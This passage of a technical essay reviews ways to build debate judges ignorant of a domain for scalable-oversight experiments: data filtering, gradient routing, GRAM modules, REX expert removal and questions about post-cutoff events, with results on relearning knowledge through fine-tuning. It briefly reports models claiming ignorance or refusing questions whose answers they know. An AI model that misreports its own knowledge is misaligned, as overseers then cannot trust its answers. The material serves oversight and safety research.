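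The last row is the method that Glarou and Jaggi propose. Every 50 steps of ordinary training on filtered text, they take one step of gradient ascent on some of the deleted medical documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The loss of medical knowledge is then much harder to reverse, with relatively little damage to the model's knowledge of biology. That resistance matters less for a judge, because no attacker is trying to retrain it. Pushing a model away from medical text could also make it worse at reading a medical debate, which the study did not test.

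### Documents the filter misses

O'Brien and colleagues tested their keyword list on labelled documents. The list flagged 98% of the relevant ones (recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant (precision). *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites these figures as an example of how hard it is to get good labels at scale.

But the 44% is specific to that test. Over a third of the test documents were relevant, far more than in a normal web corpus, and many of the others were biology papers or web pages that the list had already flagged. O'Brien and colleagues also made a looser filter, which deleted a flagged document only if the classifier gave it a more than 50% chance of being relevant. That filter removed 0.94% of the web documents, compared with 8.42% for the keyword list. If the classifier was roughly right, almost nine in ten of the documents that the keyword list deleted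 were harmless.

The deleted documents support this. They included a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. O’Brien and colleagues concede that their filters probably have many false positives. They did not measure the filters' accuracy on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

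The same figures allow a rough estimate of how many relevant documents the list missed. The web corpus had about 410 million documents. If the looser filter's 0.94% approximates the relevant documents that the list caught, and the list caught 98% of them all, then about 80,000 stayed in. The real number could be much higher, because the researchers tested the list mostly on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and recall may be lower for novels, forum posts or other languages.

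Medicine would be harder to filter with keywords. The word "phlebovirus" rarely appears outside virology, but medical words like "blood", "heart" and "pain" are common in all kinds of writing. A list of technical terms would miss a forum post that says "don't take Advil if you're on blood thinners", and adding everyday words to the list would delete much of the web.

### Stray passages in harmless documents

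Even a perfect document classifier would leave some medical text, because many pages mention medicine without being about it. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of documents in their corpus contained no medical tokens, while 37% were more than a tenth medical. The remaining 40% contained a small amount of medical text, and deleting them all would also remove a lot of unrelated text.

Models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English web pages that occasionally quoted a few words of French. It picked up some basic French.

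Document filtering also removes text from outside the domain. The document classifier flagged 18% of the corpus, but only half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical, so deleting the documents removed about as much non-medical text as medical text.

When a judge stands in for a layperson, a few stray passages about the domain in its training data may be useful. A person who has never studied medicine has still read novels in which someone has a stroke and heard relatives talk about their prescriptions. A model trained on text with every medical word removed would know less about medicine than any adult. Document filtering leaves casual mentions in, so it might produce a model closer to a layperson, although nobody seems to have compared filtered models with laypeople question by question.

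### Piecing together scattered hints

A filter can remove every statement of a fact and still leave enough evidence for the model to infer it. Suppose a filter removes every statement that taking warfarin with ibuprofen is dangerous. Warfarin is also a rat poison that kills by causing internal bleeding, so pages about pest control may still explain what it does, and a running forum may mention that ibuprofen upsets the stomach. A model trained on both has part of the explanation for why the combination is dangerous.

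In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can combine evidence in this way during training. They gave five real cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on their distances and directions from known cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so each example alone revealed little about a city's location. They then asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the distances.

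The model named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred. In a question about which food people eat in the unnamed city, it gave the correct option a probability of 57%, even when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. In another task, models learned from individual coin flips whether a coin was biased. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, so the models must have combined evidence from many training examples.

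This ability was unreliable in 2024. Models often failed when the hidden pattern was more complicated, such as a mixture of two mathematical functions. Treutlein and colleagues also built their training data so that every example pointed to one of a few hidden facts. In ordinary pretraining, the relevant hints are far apart and surrounded by unrelated text, and the researchers thought the models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge from such hints. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, and current models are much stronger than either.

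A topic classifier is poorly suited to catching such hints because it detects text about medicine, and the pest-control page is not about medicine. Rathi and Radford note the same limitation in their classifier and suggest filtering text by its measured influence on the model's abilities. That would require a reliable estimate of each piece of text's influence.

A well-read layperson could also connect rat poison with bleeding. Such inferences therefore distort an experiment only when the model combines millions of hints and reaches conclusions no layperson would.

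### How much to delete

Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it flag more text, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. Among models with the same level of medical knowledge, those trained with token filtering predicted biology papers better than those trained with document filtering. This measure favours token filtering more clearly than Glarou and Jaggi's answer losses do.

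When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, the first small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, and further increases mattered less and less. Real classifiers probably don't err at random, so this is only a rough guide. A classifier may miss the same kind of passage every time, which would leave the judge knowing some parts of the domain well, and an average score could hide this.

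A poor classifier can still make a useful filter if the experimenter sets the threshold low enough. The filter then deletes almost all the medical text and much of the other text, so the model has to learn the other subjects from what remains. This harms larger models less because they learn more from each example. But the most aggressive filters made the models somewhat worse at every subject, including those the experimenter wanted to keep.

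The weak filter of O'Brien and colleagues shows that a filter can be more precise without leaving the model much less ignorant. In the second training phase, it kept almost half the documents that the strong filter deleted. The completion score rose by only about two points, still close to chance, and the multiple-choice score fell slightly.

Experimenters in other fields may not have a ready-made set of features for labelling tokens, so Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, which a language model can easily supply. These classifiers were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens, and filters built on them still worked well.

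A classifier also needs a definition of the domain. Rathi and Radford counted symptoms, treatments, drugs, physiology and disease as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health, pregnancy or childcare. Pages about pregnancy could therefore stay in the training data, and some of them warn against ibuprofen. An experimenter should write the debate questions and the definition together, then check that the topics outside the definition do not give away the answers.

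The filter also has to run from the beginning of pretraining, so an experimenter can't take a half-trained general model and filter only the remaining data. When Rathi and Radford started the filter 40% of the way through, it was about ten times less effective.

### From these models to a capable judge

The largest models in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and the largest in the token-filtering experiments had 1.8 billion. The 6.9-billion-parameter models scored about 45% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and had not been fully post-trained as assistants. None of these studies tested a filtered model as a debate judge, and models this weak would probably judge debates badly even on subjects they know.

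The results from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

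The amount of text a filter misses also grows with the training data. Suppose a tenth of all tokens are medical and the filter catches 90% of them. In the roughly 36 billion tokens needed to train a 1.8-billion-parameter model, it would miss 360 million medical tokens. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, it would miss 100 billion, almost three times the smaller model's training data. Many of these would be vague or repetitive, but a frontier-size model could plausibly learn a good deal of medicine from them. To miss only 360 million in the larger corpus, the filter would have to catch 99.96% of the medical tokens.

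Post-training can also bring the subject back. Collections of example conversations often include health questions, and another model that knows medicine may have written the answers. The experimenter has to filter this data, including any debates used to train the judge, as carefully as the pretraining text. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their extra multiple-choice practice questions with the keyword list before giving them to their models.

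O'Brien and colleagues released both the filtered and unfiltered versions of their models, which have the same design and were trained on the same number of tokens. The two versions could serve as judges that differ mainly in their training data, which the comparison between people and models by Carro and colleagues lacked. An experimenter could give both the same debates about virology and compare how much each one gains. However, the unfiltered version scored only 36% on the completion test, so the two would differ much less in knowledge than a frontier model and a layperson do.

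## Confining the domain to parts of the network that can be switched off

Gradient routing keeps most of what a model learns from medical text in a part of the network that the experimenter can switch off. One pretrained model can therefore serve as both the informed and the ignorant judge, whereas filtering the data requires pretraining two. Gradient routing also reduces the effect of medical text that a filter misses, which would otherwise train the whole model.

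### How the training works

In the forward pass of a training step, the network reads a text and predicts each next token. In the backward pass, the training procedure calculates a gradient for each weight and uses the gradients to adjust the weights. A weight's gradient is how much a small change in that weight would change the loss. Normally every weight takes part in both passes. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed blocking some of the gradients depending on the text, so that the experimenter decides which weights learn from which documents.

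In December 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues introduced a stricter version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. A language model is a stack of blocks, each with attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a larger number of hidden units, which process each token separately. The experimenter reserves a few heads and units in every block for the target domain and uses a classifier to sort the training text into three groups.

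| Training text | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target domain | Whole network | Reserved part only |
| Confidently labelled as general | Everything except the reserved part | Everything except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Whole network | Whole network |

During training on a labelled page about warfarin, the model can use everything it has learned about English and chemistry to predict the next word, but only the reserved weights change. After training, the experimenter sets those weights to zero.

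The rule for general text, which the 2024 version lacked, forces the rest of the network to work without the reserved part. Cloud and colleagues trained a 700-million-parameter model and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 hidden units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on general web pages, because the whole network had come to depend on them. After a little more training on web pages, and then on two of the biology papers, the loss was only 0.18 higher on biology papers and 0.03 higher on web pages than before the deletion.

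The 2024 version also blocked gradients partway through the backward pass, which disturbs the gradients of other weights too. Shilov and colleagues calculate all the gradients normally and discard the unwanted ones just before the update.

### Why mislabelled text ends up in the reserved part

A classifier will always miss some medical pages. With gradient routing, most of what the model learns from these pages still seems to end up in the reserved part, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Their explanation is that the labelled pages build up features in the reserved part that help predict medical text. If the classifier misses a forum post about ibuprofen and blood thinners, for example, the whole network still runs on the post, so these features help predict it. The error is then fairly small, which leaves the other weights little to learn from the post.

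If this is right, absorption should fail when the reserved part does not run on the missed pages. DEMix, an older design, fits that prediction. It sends each text through only one domain's module, so unlabelled target text never reaches the target module. In tests on children's stories, deleting that module removed nothing unless every target story had a label.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target domain. They then gave it new stories with all the blocking turned off and looked at the gradients. Spanish stories mainly changed the reserved weights, and English stories mainly changed the others.

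They also estimated how much knowledge gets past the reserved part. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After removal of the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the share that got through was

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With filtering, the share is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every token the filter misses. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, the share stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish text had no label. It was higher in smaller models.

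Spanish is an easy case because it looks very different from English, and the researchers removed its labels at random. If a medical classifier kept missing the same kind of text, the reserved part of the network might never develop features for it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) lists such non-random errors as an open question.

Absorption also doesn't help when the classifier confidently labels a document as general but it contains a medical passage. The reserved part is off for that document, so the rest of the network learns the passage. An experimenter should therefore put only documents that almost certainly contain no medical text in the general group and leave the rest unlabelled. In the experiment described next, only 10% of the non-biology text was in the general group.

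### Measuring what is left: the compute ratio

These studies mostly measure knowledge by the loss on text from each domain. To make losses comparable, Roland and colleagues convert them into a compute ratio:

compute ratio = (training an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss) / (the ordinary model's full training)

The ordinary model has trained on all the data without any routing. Suppose its loss on virology papers is 2.9 after 10,000 training steps and 2.7 at the end, after 20,000. If another model has a loss of 2.9 with its virology module switched off, its compute ratio is 10,000 / 20,000 = 0.5. To read off such values, the researchers fit a curve to the ordinary model's loss,

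*L*(*s*) = *A* × (*s* + *s*₀)^(−*α*)

where *s* is the number of steps and *A*, *s*₀ and *α* are constants fitted separately for each domain.

A ratio of 0.5 does not mean the model has half the knowledge. In the example, its loss is only 7% higher than the ordinary model's. Predicting a virology paper also depends heavily on ordinary English, so a model that has never read one can still have a ratio well above zero.

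### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. The target domain was biology, whose articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each block, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. For comparison, they trained one model with a weak filter, which deleted only the biology articles, and another with a strict filter, which also deleted medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment articles.

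Their measure is similar to the compute ratio, but they fitted the curve to ordinary models of four sizes. The table gives their results as ratios. Its last column shows how much biology text each model needed during fine-tuning to predict biology as well as the ordinary model.

| Method | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Biology | Biology tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
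| Selective gradient masking | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 92 million |
| Weak filter | 1.10 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 1.15 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 92 million |
| RMU | not reported | not reported | not reported | 13 million |

The filtered models score above 1 on general knowledge because the training time saved by removing biology was used for more data on other subjects. Selective gradient masking, by contrast, slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5–6%.

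Shilov and colleagues argue that their method offers the better trade-off, because at any given level of retained knowledge their model was worse at biology. For a judge, though, the weak filter's final model looks more useful, because it was almost as bad at biology and kept far more of the neighbouring subjects. The main reason to prefer gradient masking is that larger models may learn more from the text a filter misses.

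The relearning figures suggest that gradient masking removed the knowledge much more thoroughly than RMU. But a model that is worse at everything may also relearn more slowly, so the researchers repeated the test against filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched the masked model's. The masked model took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which they interpret as a sign that some of the removal was superficial.

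All these results are measured as loss. The models were too small to answer the WMDP questions meaningfully, so nobody knows how they would have scored on a closed-book test.

### One module for each domain

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several domains at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each domain alongside the ordinary hidden units of every block. The output of such a layer is

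*h*(out) = *E*₁(*h*(in)) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*(in)) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*(in))

Here *E*₁ is the core, which always runs, and *E*₂ to *E*ₙ are the modules. Each *m* is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off.

On virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns, but the core learns only with a probability the experimenter chooses. On general text, the core runs and learns, and a random module is sometimes switched on too. This helps the core work equally well with a module on or off.

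The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models and four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The models trained on about 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million tokens from each domain. The general text included scientific papers in the same format as the domain papers, so that a module could not lower the loss just by learning that format.

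Roland and colleagues compared five settings of one GRAM model (all modules off, or only one on) with five separately trained filtered models. GRAM performed similarly to the filtered models on general text, the domain it kept and the domains it removed, with a fifth as much training. They give exact averages for a smaller version of the experiment, in which a 26-million-parameter model was trained on children's stories, with four story topics as the domains.

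| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Maximum-entropy unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratio depends heavily on the domain. Filtered models had a ratio of 0.78 on removed topics. A story about aliens is mostly ordinary English, so a model can predict much of it without having read another one. For biology on Wikipedia, filtering gave a ratio of 0.05. Ratios from different studies therefore can't be compared directly, and comparing GRAM with filtering on the same data is more useful.

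GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, the researchers hid the labels of half the training data. The ratio on removed domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, which treated all unlabelled text as general. On general text, GRAM's ratio was 0.96, slightly lower than filtering's 0.99.

The researchers also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more text for the larger ones. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and the ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew, though the two largest sizes had only one run each. The ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, larger models were still better at the domains they were supposed to lack, so a large judge with its virology module off could know more virology than a small one.

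A simpler method performed about as well as GRAM in most of these tests. The experimenter trains a model on filtered text, then trains a detachable low-rank adapter on the missing domain. Performance fell when several adapters were attached together, while GRAM's modules combined well, but a judge that lacks only medicine needs only one adapter. For such a judge, GRAM's main advantage is that it works better when labels are missing.

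### One network as two judges

A GRAM model is appealing for oversight experiments because it can serve as both the ignorant judge, with its medical module off, and the informed judge, with the module on. The filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released come from separate training runs, so their weights differ throughout. The two GRAM judges share the same core, which would make it easier to attribute a difference in their verdicts to medical knowledge.

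The module can also be partly on. Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1 and found that performance on its domain rose steadily as the number increased, while performance on general text stayed the same. An experimenter could use this to measure how much a judge has to know before debate stops helping it.

This use is only a proposal, and no published study seems to have used a switchable model as a debate judge. Roland and colleagues developed the modules to give vetted users access to dangerous knowledge while withholding it from everyone else. *Gradient Routing* describes one of its experiments as scalable oversight, but that experiment trains a small agent to reach the right kind of square on a five-by-five grid.

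The informed judge also has to know the domain well, and the standard settings don't guarantee that. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model's ratio on biology was only 0.15 before the researchers removed the reserved part, because the labelled biology articles could update only a few of its weights. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more units and let biology text update some of the shared weights, the ratio was 0.70 with the reserved part and 0.12 without it.

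GRAM has a similar trade-off. In the experiment with children's stories, the researchers varied how often text from a domain updated the core. Going from never to always raised the ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics kept and from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics removed. In the 800-million-parameter models, domain text updated the core directly half the time. A judge would probably need a lower rate.

Switching a module on can also change the judge's general ability. When no module ran on general stories during training, the ratio on those stories was 0.98 with the modules off and 0.87 with one on. The informed judge would then be worse outside the domain, which would spoil its comparison with the uninformed judge. When a random module ran on about half the general text during training, the ratio was about 0.93 with or without a module on.

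### Choosing the domain later

GRAM and selective gradient masking both require the experimenter to choose the domain before pretraining, so a model built to forget virology can't later be made to forget law. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that gives each source, rather than each domain, its own combination of units from a shared pool. Switching off the units for one Wikipedia article largely removed facts that appeared only in that article, but facts that also appeared elsewhere survived. This could produce a judge that behaves as if it had not read one particular text. The method is less suited to removing medical knowledge, because thousands of sources repeat the same facts.

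*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces REX, a method that moves knowledge within a finished model and so requires no pretraining. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. It first copies the experts that are much more active on biology text than on general text, and weakens the originals. In further training, biology text updates only the copies and general text updates only the original experts, while the router learns to send biology text to the copies. The experimenter then removes the copies and suppresses any remaining biology knowledge with a light round of RMU.

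Jin and colleagues tested REX on three models far more capable than any in the pretraining experiments. The table shows their scores on the four-choice WMDP biology questions, with the new experts attached and with them removed. The last two columns give the scores after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with the life-science material removed.

| Model | Original | Attached | Removed | Attached, after fine-tuning | Removed, after fine-tuning |
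|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 80.8% | 32.4% | 81.7% | 42.8% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 71.0% | 33.6% | 76.4% | 41.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 61.9% | 29.6% | 78.6% | 55.0% |

The two versions of Qwen3.5 are the closest thing yet to a capable judge whose knowledge of a domain can be switched off. Before the fine-tuning, they differed by 48 points on biology but by only 3 on MMLU (80.1% against 77.2%). Most of that MMLU drop came from biology and health subjects.

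Removing the experts accounted for only part of the drop in Intern-S2's score. Before RMU, the model scored 79.4% with the new experts and 64.3% without them, so much of the knowledge was still in the shared weights. RMU was mainly responsible for bringing the score down to 29.6%. The rise to 55.0% after fine-tuning on unrelated material suggests that RMU had suppressed this knowledge without removing it.

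The other two models resisted fine-tuning better. RMU alone lowered Qwen3.5's score to 44.1%, but the same fine-tuning raised it back to 78.3%. With REX, the score after fine-tuning was 42.8%. That score is also hard to interpret, because clues in the answer options can account for it. Fine-tuning may have restored some biology knowledge or made the model better at using those clues. A completion test would help distinguish the two.

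Jin and colleagues fine-tuned each model with the new experts attached, so that the experts could absorb anything related to biology, and then removed them. An experimenter could train a judge on example debates in the same way. It is unknown whether this would work with GRAM, because Roland and colleagues have not tested any post-training, and they list instruction tuning as an open problem.

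## Asking about facts newer than the judge's training data

An experimenter can also leave the judge unchanged and ask about something it cannot have read, such as a drug trial published after its release. This requires neither unlearning nor filtering medical text out of the training data, and it doesn't impair the judge's reading or reasoning.

An experimenter can write questions about events after an existing model's training data ends, or train a new model only on text from before a chosen date, which may be last year or a century ago. The existing model is usually much better at reading comprehension, but the new one leaves more years to ask about, and its developers know what text it was trained on. Telling an up-to-date model to pretend that it is still 2023 is different, because the later knowledge remains in its weights.

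### Writing the questions

The experimenter first picks a date. The safest is the day the developer released that exact version of the model, because its weights can't contain anything later. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this a strict upper bound on what a model knows. A stated cutoff is only meant to tell users when answers may become unreliable. Using the release date excludes facts from the months between the two dates. For example, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Haiku 4.5 and released it that October.

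Each fact also needs a date, which should be the day it first became public. Researchers who publish a trial in March 2026 may have presented the result at a conference in September 2025, and a judge released that October could have been trained on it.

A recent fact can still be easy to guess. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, had a language model draw about 8,400 candidate questions from news reports, checked them all by hand and kept 1,713. They rejected a question asking for the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 and kept one asking for the victim of a shooting outside a New York hotel in December 2024. Another of their good examples is dated April 3, 2024, but asks about the 2022 Grammy Awards. This may be a typing error, but a misdated question could let a judge answer from memory.

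In an invented example, a judge released in October 2025 is given two questions about trials first reported in March 2026. The first is which of two established blood thinners caused fewer serious bleeds after hip surgery. Earlier, smaller trials disagreed, and nobody had published interim results. Even a judge that knows all the pharmacology of 2025 has little reason to prefer either answer. The judge gives the first drug an average probability of 52% over repeated runs with the answers in both orders, so the question passes.

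The other question is whether patients on warfarin bled more with ibuprofen or with paracetamol. This trial is just as new, but the judge can predict the result from ibuprofen's effects on platelets and the stomach, and it gives ibuprofen a probability of 96%. The question therefore fails, even though the answer isn't in the judge's training data. Asking whether the bleeding rate was about two or four times as high with ibuprofen might work instead.

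Knowing that a question can already be graded can also give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer that could be confirmed by 2025 is "no". Questions written from news reports have a related bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. In one such set, even weak classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right. Offering two equally specific answers, as the hip-surgery question does, avoids some of this bias.

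The debaters need evidence that the judge lacks. If they are copies of the judge, they don't know the trial's result either, so the experimenter has to give them the report. This setup resembles hiding a story from the judge, except that the judge knows the surrounding field. If a tool verifies quotations, a debater can end the debate by quoting the sentence that states the result. The experimenter could withhold that sentence from the debaters, or leave quotations unverified.

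Newer models could instead debate from stored knowledge, without documents. GPT-6 Astra has a stated cutoff of April 30, 2026, six and a half months after the release of Haiku 4.5. It could debate events from those months with Haiku as the judge, provided that it answers the questions correctly in a closed-book test.

Finally, the experimenter measures the judge's blind accuracy on the whole set. If every fact became public after the judge's release, a score clearly above chance suggests that the events were predictable or the wording contained clues. Older models can provide a second check. In *FinCutBench* (2026), Li, Wan and colleagues tested four older Qwen2.5 models on four-choice questions about financial news. The models' average accuracy was generally close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the wording contained few clues to the answers.

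Experimenters should remove predictable questions based on the judge's confidence, not on whether it answered correctly. Suppose a judge guesses on 100 two-choice questions and gets 50 right. Removing those 50 leaves only the questions it guessed wrong. If it tends to repeat its guesses, its blind accuracy on the remaining questions will be far below 50%, and almost any change after the debate will look like an improvement.

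### Why the stated cutoff is unreliable

FinCutBench contains 9,000 questions, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Each asks about a fact that became public in that month. To find where a model's knowledge ends, Li and colleagues first test whether its accuracy falls significantly over time. If it does, they fit a curve with three parts:

- *H* up to month *S*
- *H* − (*H* − *L*) × (*t* − *S*) / (*B* − *S*) between *S* and *B*
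- *L* from month *B* onwards

Here *t* is the month, *H* is the accuracy while the model still knows the news well, *L* is the level accuracy falls to, and *B* is the month measured as the boundary. To see how much *B* depends on the particular questions, the researchers repeat the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the questions. The last column gives the central 90% of the resulting dates.

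| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 – April 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 | March – June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 | March – June 2026 |
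| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March – July 2026 |

If a model knew everything up to its stated cutoff and nothing afterwards, its boundary would be the month after that cutoff. That month is March for Sol and May for Astra, but both measured boundaries are in June. Astra therefore seems to know some of May's news. Sol's result is less certain because its range includes March.

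A model's knowledge also ends gradually and at different times for different topics, which a single cutoff date doesn't show. The fitted accuracy of Haiku 5.5 starts to fall in October 2025 and levels off eight months later. Its knowledge boundary is March 2026 for market movements but August for economic policy, two months after the stated cutoff. A test using events from July onward could therefore still include policy decisions covered in the judge's training data.

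A model's knowledge may also include individual facts from after the boundary. Given only a company's name and a quarter, Sol gave the correct earnings per share for 87% of the results published before its knowledge began to fade, and for 31% of those published after the boundary. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5 cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger, so many of the correct answers about the later results may be guesses.

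Models know some facts newer than their stated cutoff partly because developers collect post-training data after pretraining data. Paleka and colleagues note that the stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, while later user ratings add some newer information. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of all training data. Questions about events between those dates would be unsafe because the model may already know the answers.

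Information can also reach the judge through its prompt. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the hidden instructions in Anthropic's Claude app named the president inaugurated in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. An experimenter can avoid this by using a fixed version of the model with their own instructions and no search tool.

Search engines' date filters are also unreliable. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January–September 2024. One result was dated January 14 but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. Web pages change without getting a new date, so debaters should work from a fixed set of documents that the experimenter has checked.

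### Old pages, refusals and harder questions

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found errors in the other direction. The study measured how well models predicted monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023. It defined a model's effective cutoff as the month whose versions the model predicted best. The training data for the RedPajama models included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models' effective cutoff was in mid-2019.

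Cheng and colleagues traced the difference to the training data. New web crawls contain many old copies of Wikipedia pages, and deduplication often misses copies with small changes. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama were from before 2023.

A model's effective cutoff shows which period's text it resembles most, and that period can be much earlier than its newest training data. The RedPajama models' training data included Wikipedia from 2023, so questions starting in mid-2019 would cover almost four years of events that the models could have been trained on. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied the same method to five more models and also found that small OLMo 2 models' answers about 18 recurring facts did not consistently point to the same date.

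Asking a model for its cutoff is even less useful. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, while OpenAI put it in 2024 and Pęzik and colleagues measured a drop in September 2023. They also point out that models may refuse questions about events after their stated cutoff even if their training data covers those events. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47% of questions about events between February 2023 and December 2024, and 95% of questions about later events.

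A refusal can therefore hide knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it said there was no public record of a meeting. When they changed the knowledge cutoff stated in its instructions from October to November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They concede that it may have guessed, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. A judge that has to choose between two answers can't refuse, so this knowledge could affect its verdict.

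A drop in accuracy after some date doesn't prove ignorance either, because later questions may just be harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) corrects for this on dated programming problems by comparing the tested model with control models whose training data ends after the last problem. The basic idea is

leakage = (model's score before − after its cutoff) − (controls' score before − after the same date)

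If the model falls from 60% to 40% and the controls fall from 60% to 50%, ten points of the model's drop come from harder problems. The other ten are evidence that the model had seen some of the earlier solutions. This comparison works only if the model and the controls would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which was not the case for GPT-5 and its controls.

### Training a model on text from before 1931

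A developer who trains a model from scratch can choose its knowledge cutoff. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They used books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published by then are in the public domain in the United States.

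Warfarin went on sale as a rat poison in 1948 and ibuprofen as a medicine in 1969, so talkie should know neither. To check how well the cutoff held, Levine and colleagues measured how surprising the model found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The measure is

surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) / length in bytes

A 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ would have a surprise of 1.2 bits per byte. Average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

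Some later information still got into the training data. An earlier seven-billion-parameter version named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, although it got some of the dates wrong. The 13-billion-parameter model also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic wording, but it missed some. Library records can misdate a modern document, and a modern edition of an old book may have a new introduction or footnotes.

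In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) measured how often such knowledge appears in models' answers. They asked several historical models to explain 1,744 events and give the year of each, and another language model graded the answers. The lenient score requires correct information beyond the wording of the question, and the strict score also requires the right year.

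| Model | Before the cutoff, strict | Before, lenient | After the cutoff, strict | After, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, before post-training | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, after post-training | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, after post-training | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The post-trained talkie showed knowledge of about nine of the 1,025 later events. This is reassuring, but the events run up to 2025, so the average could hide much better knowledge of the 1930s and 1940s, the period of the leaks that Levine and colleagues describe. An experimenter using talkie would do better to ask about events from the 1960s onwards. The low score before post-training is also weak evidence of ignorance, since the model could then explain few events from any period.

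### Poor scans and modern teachers

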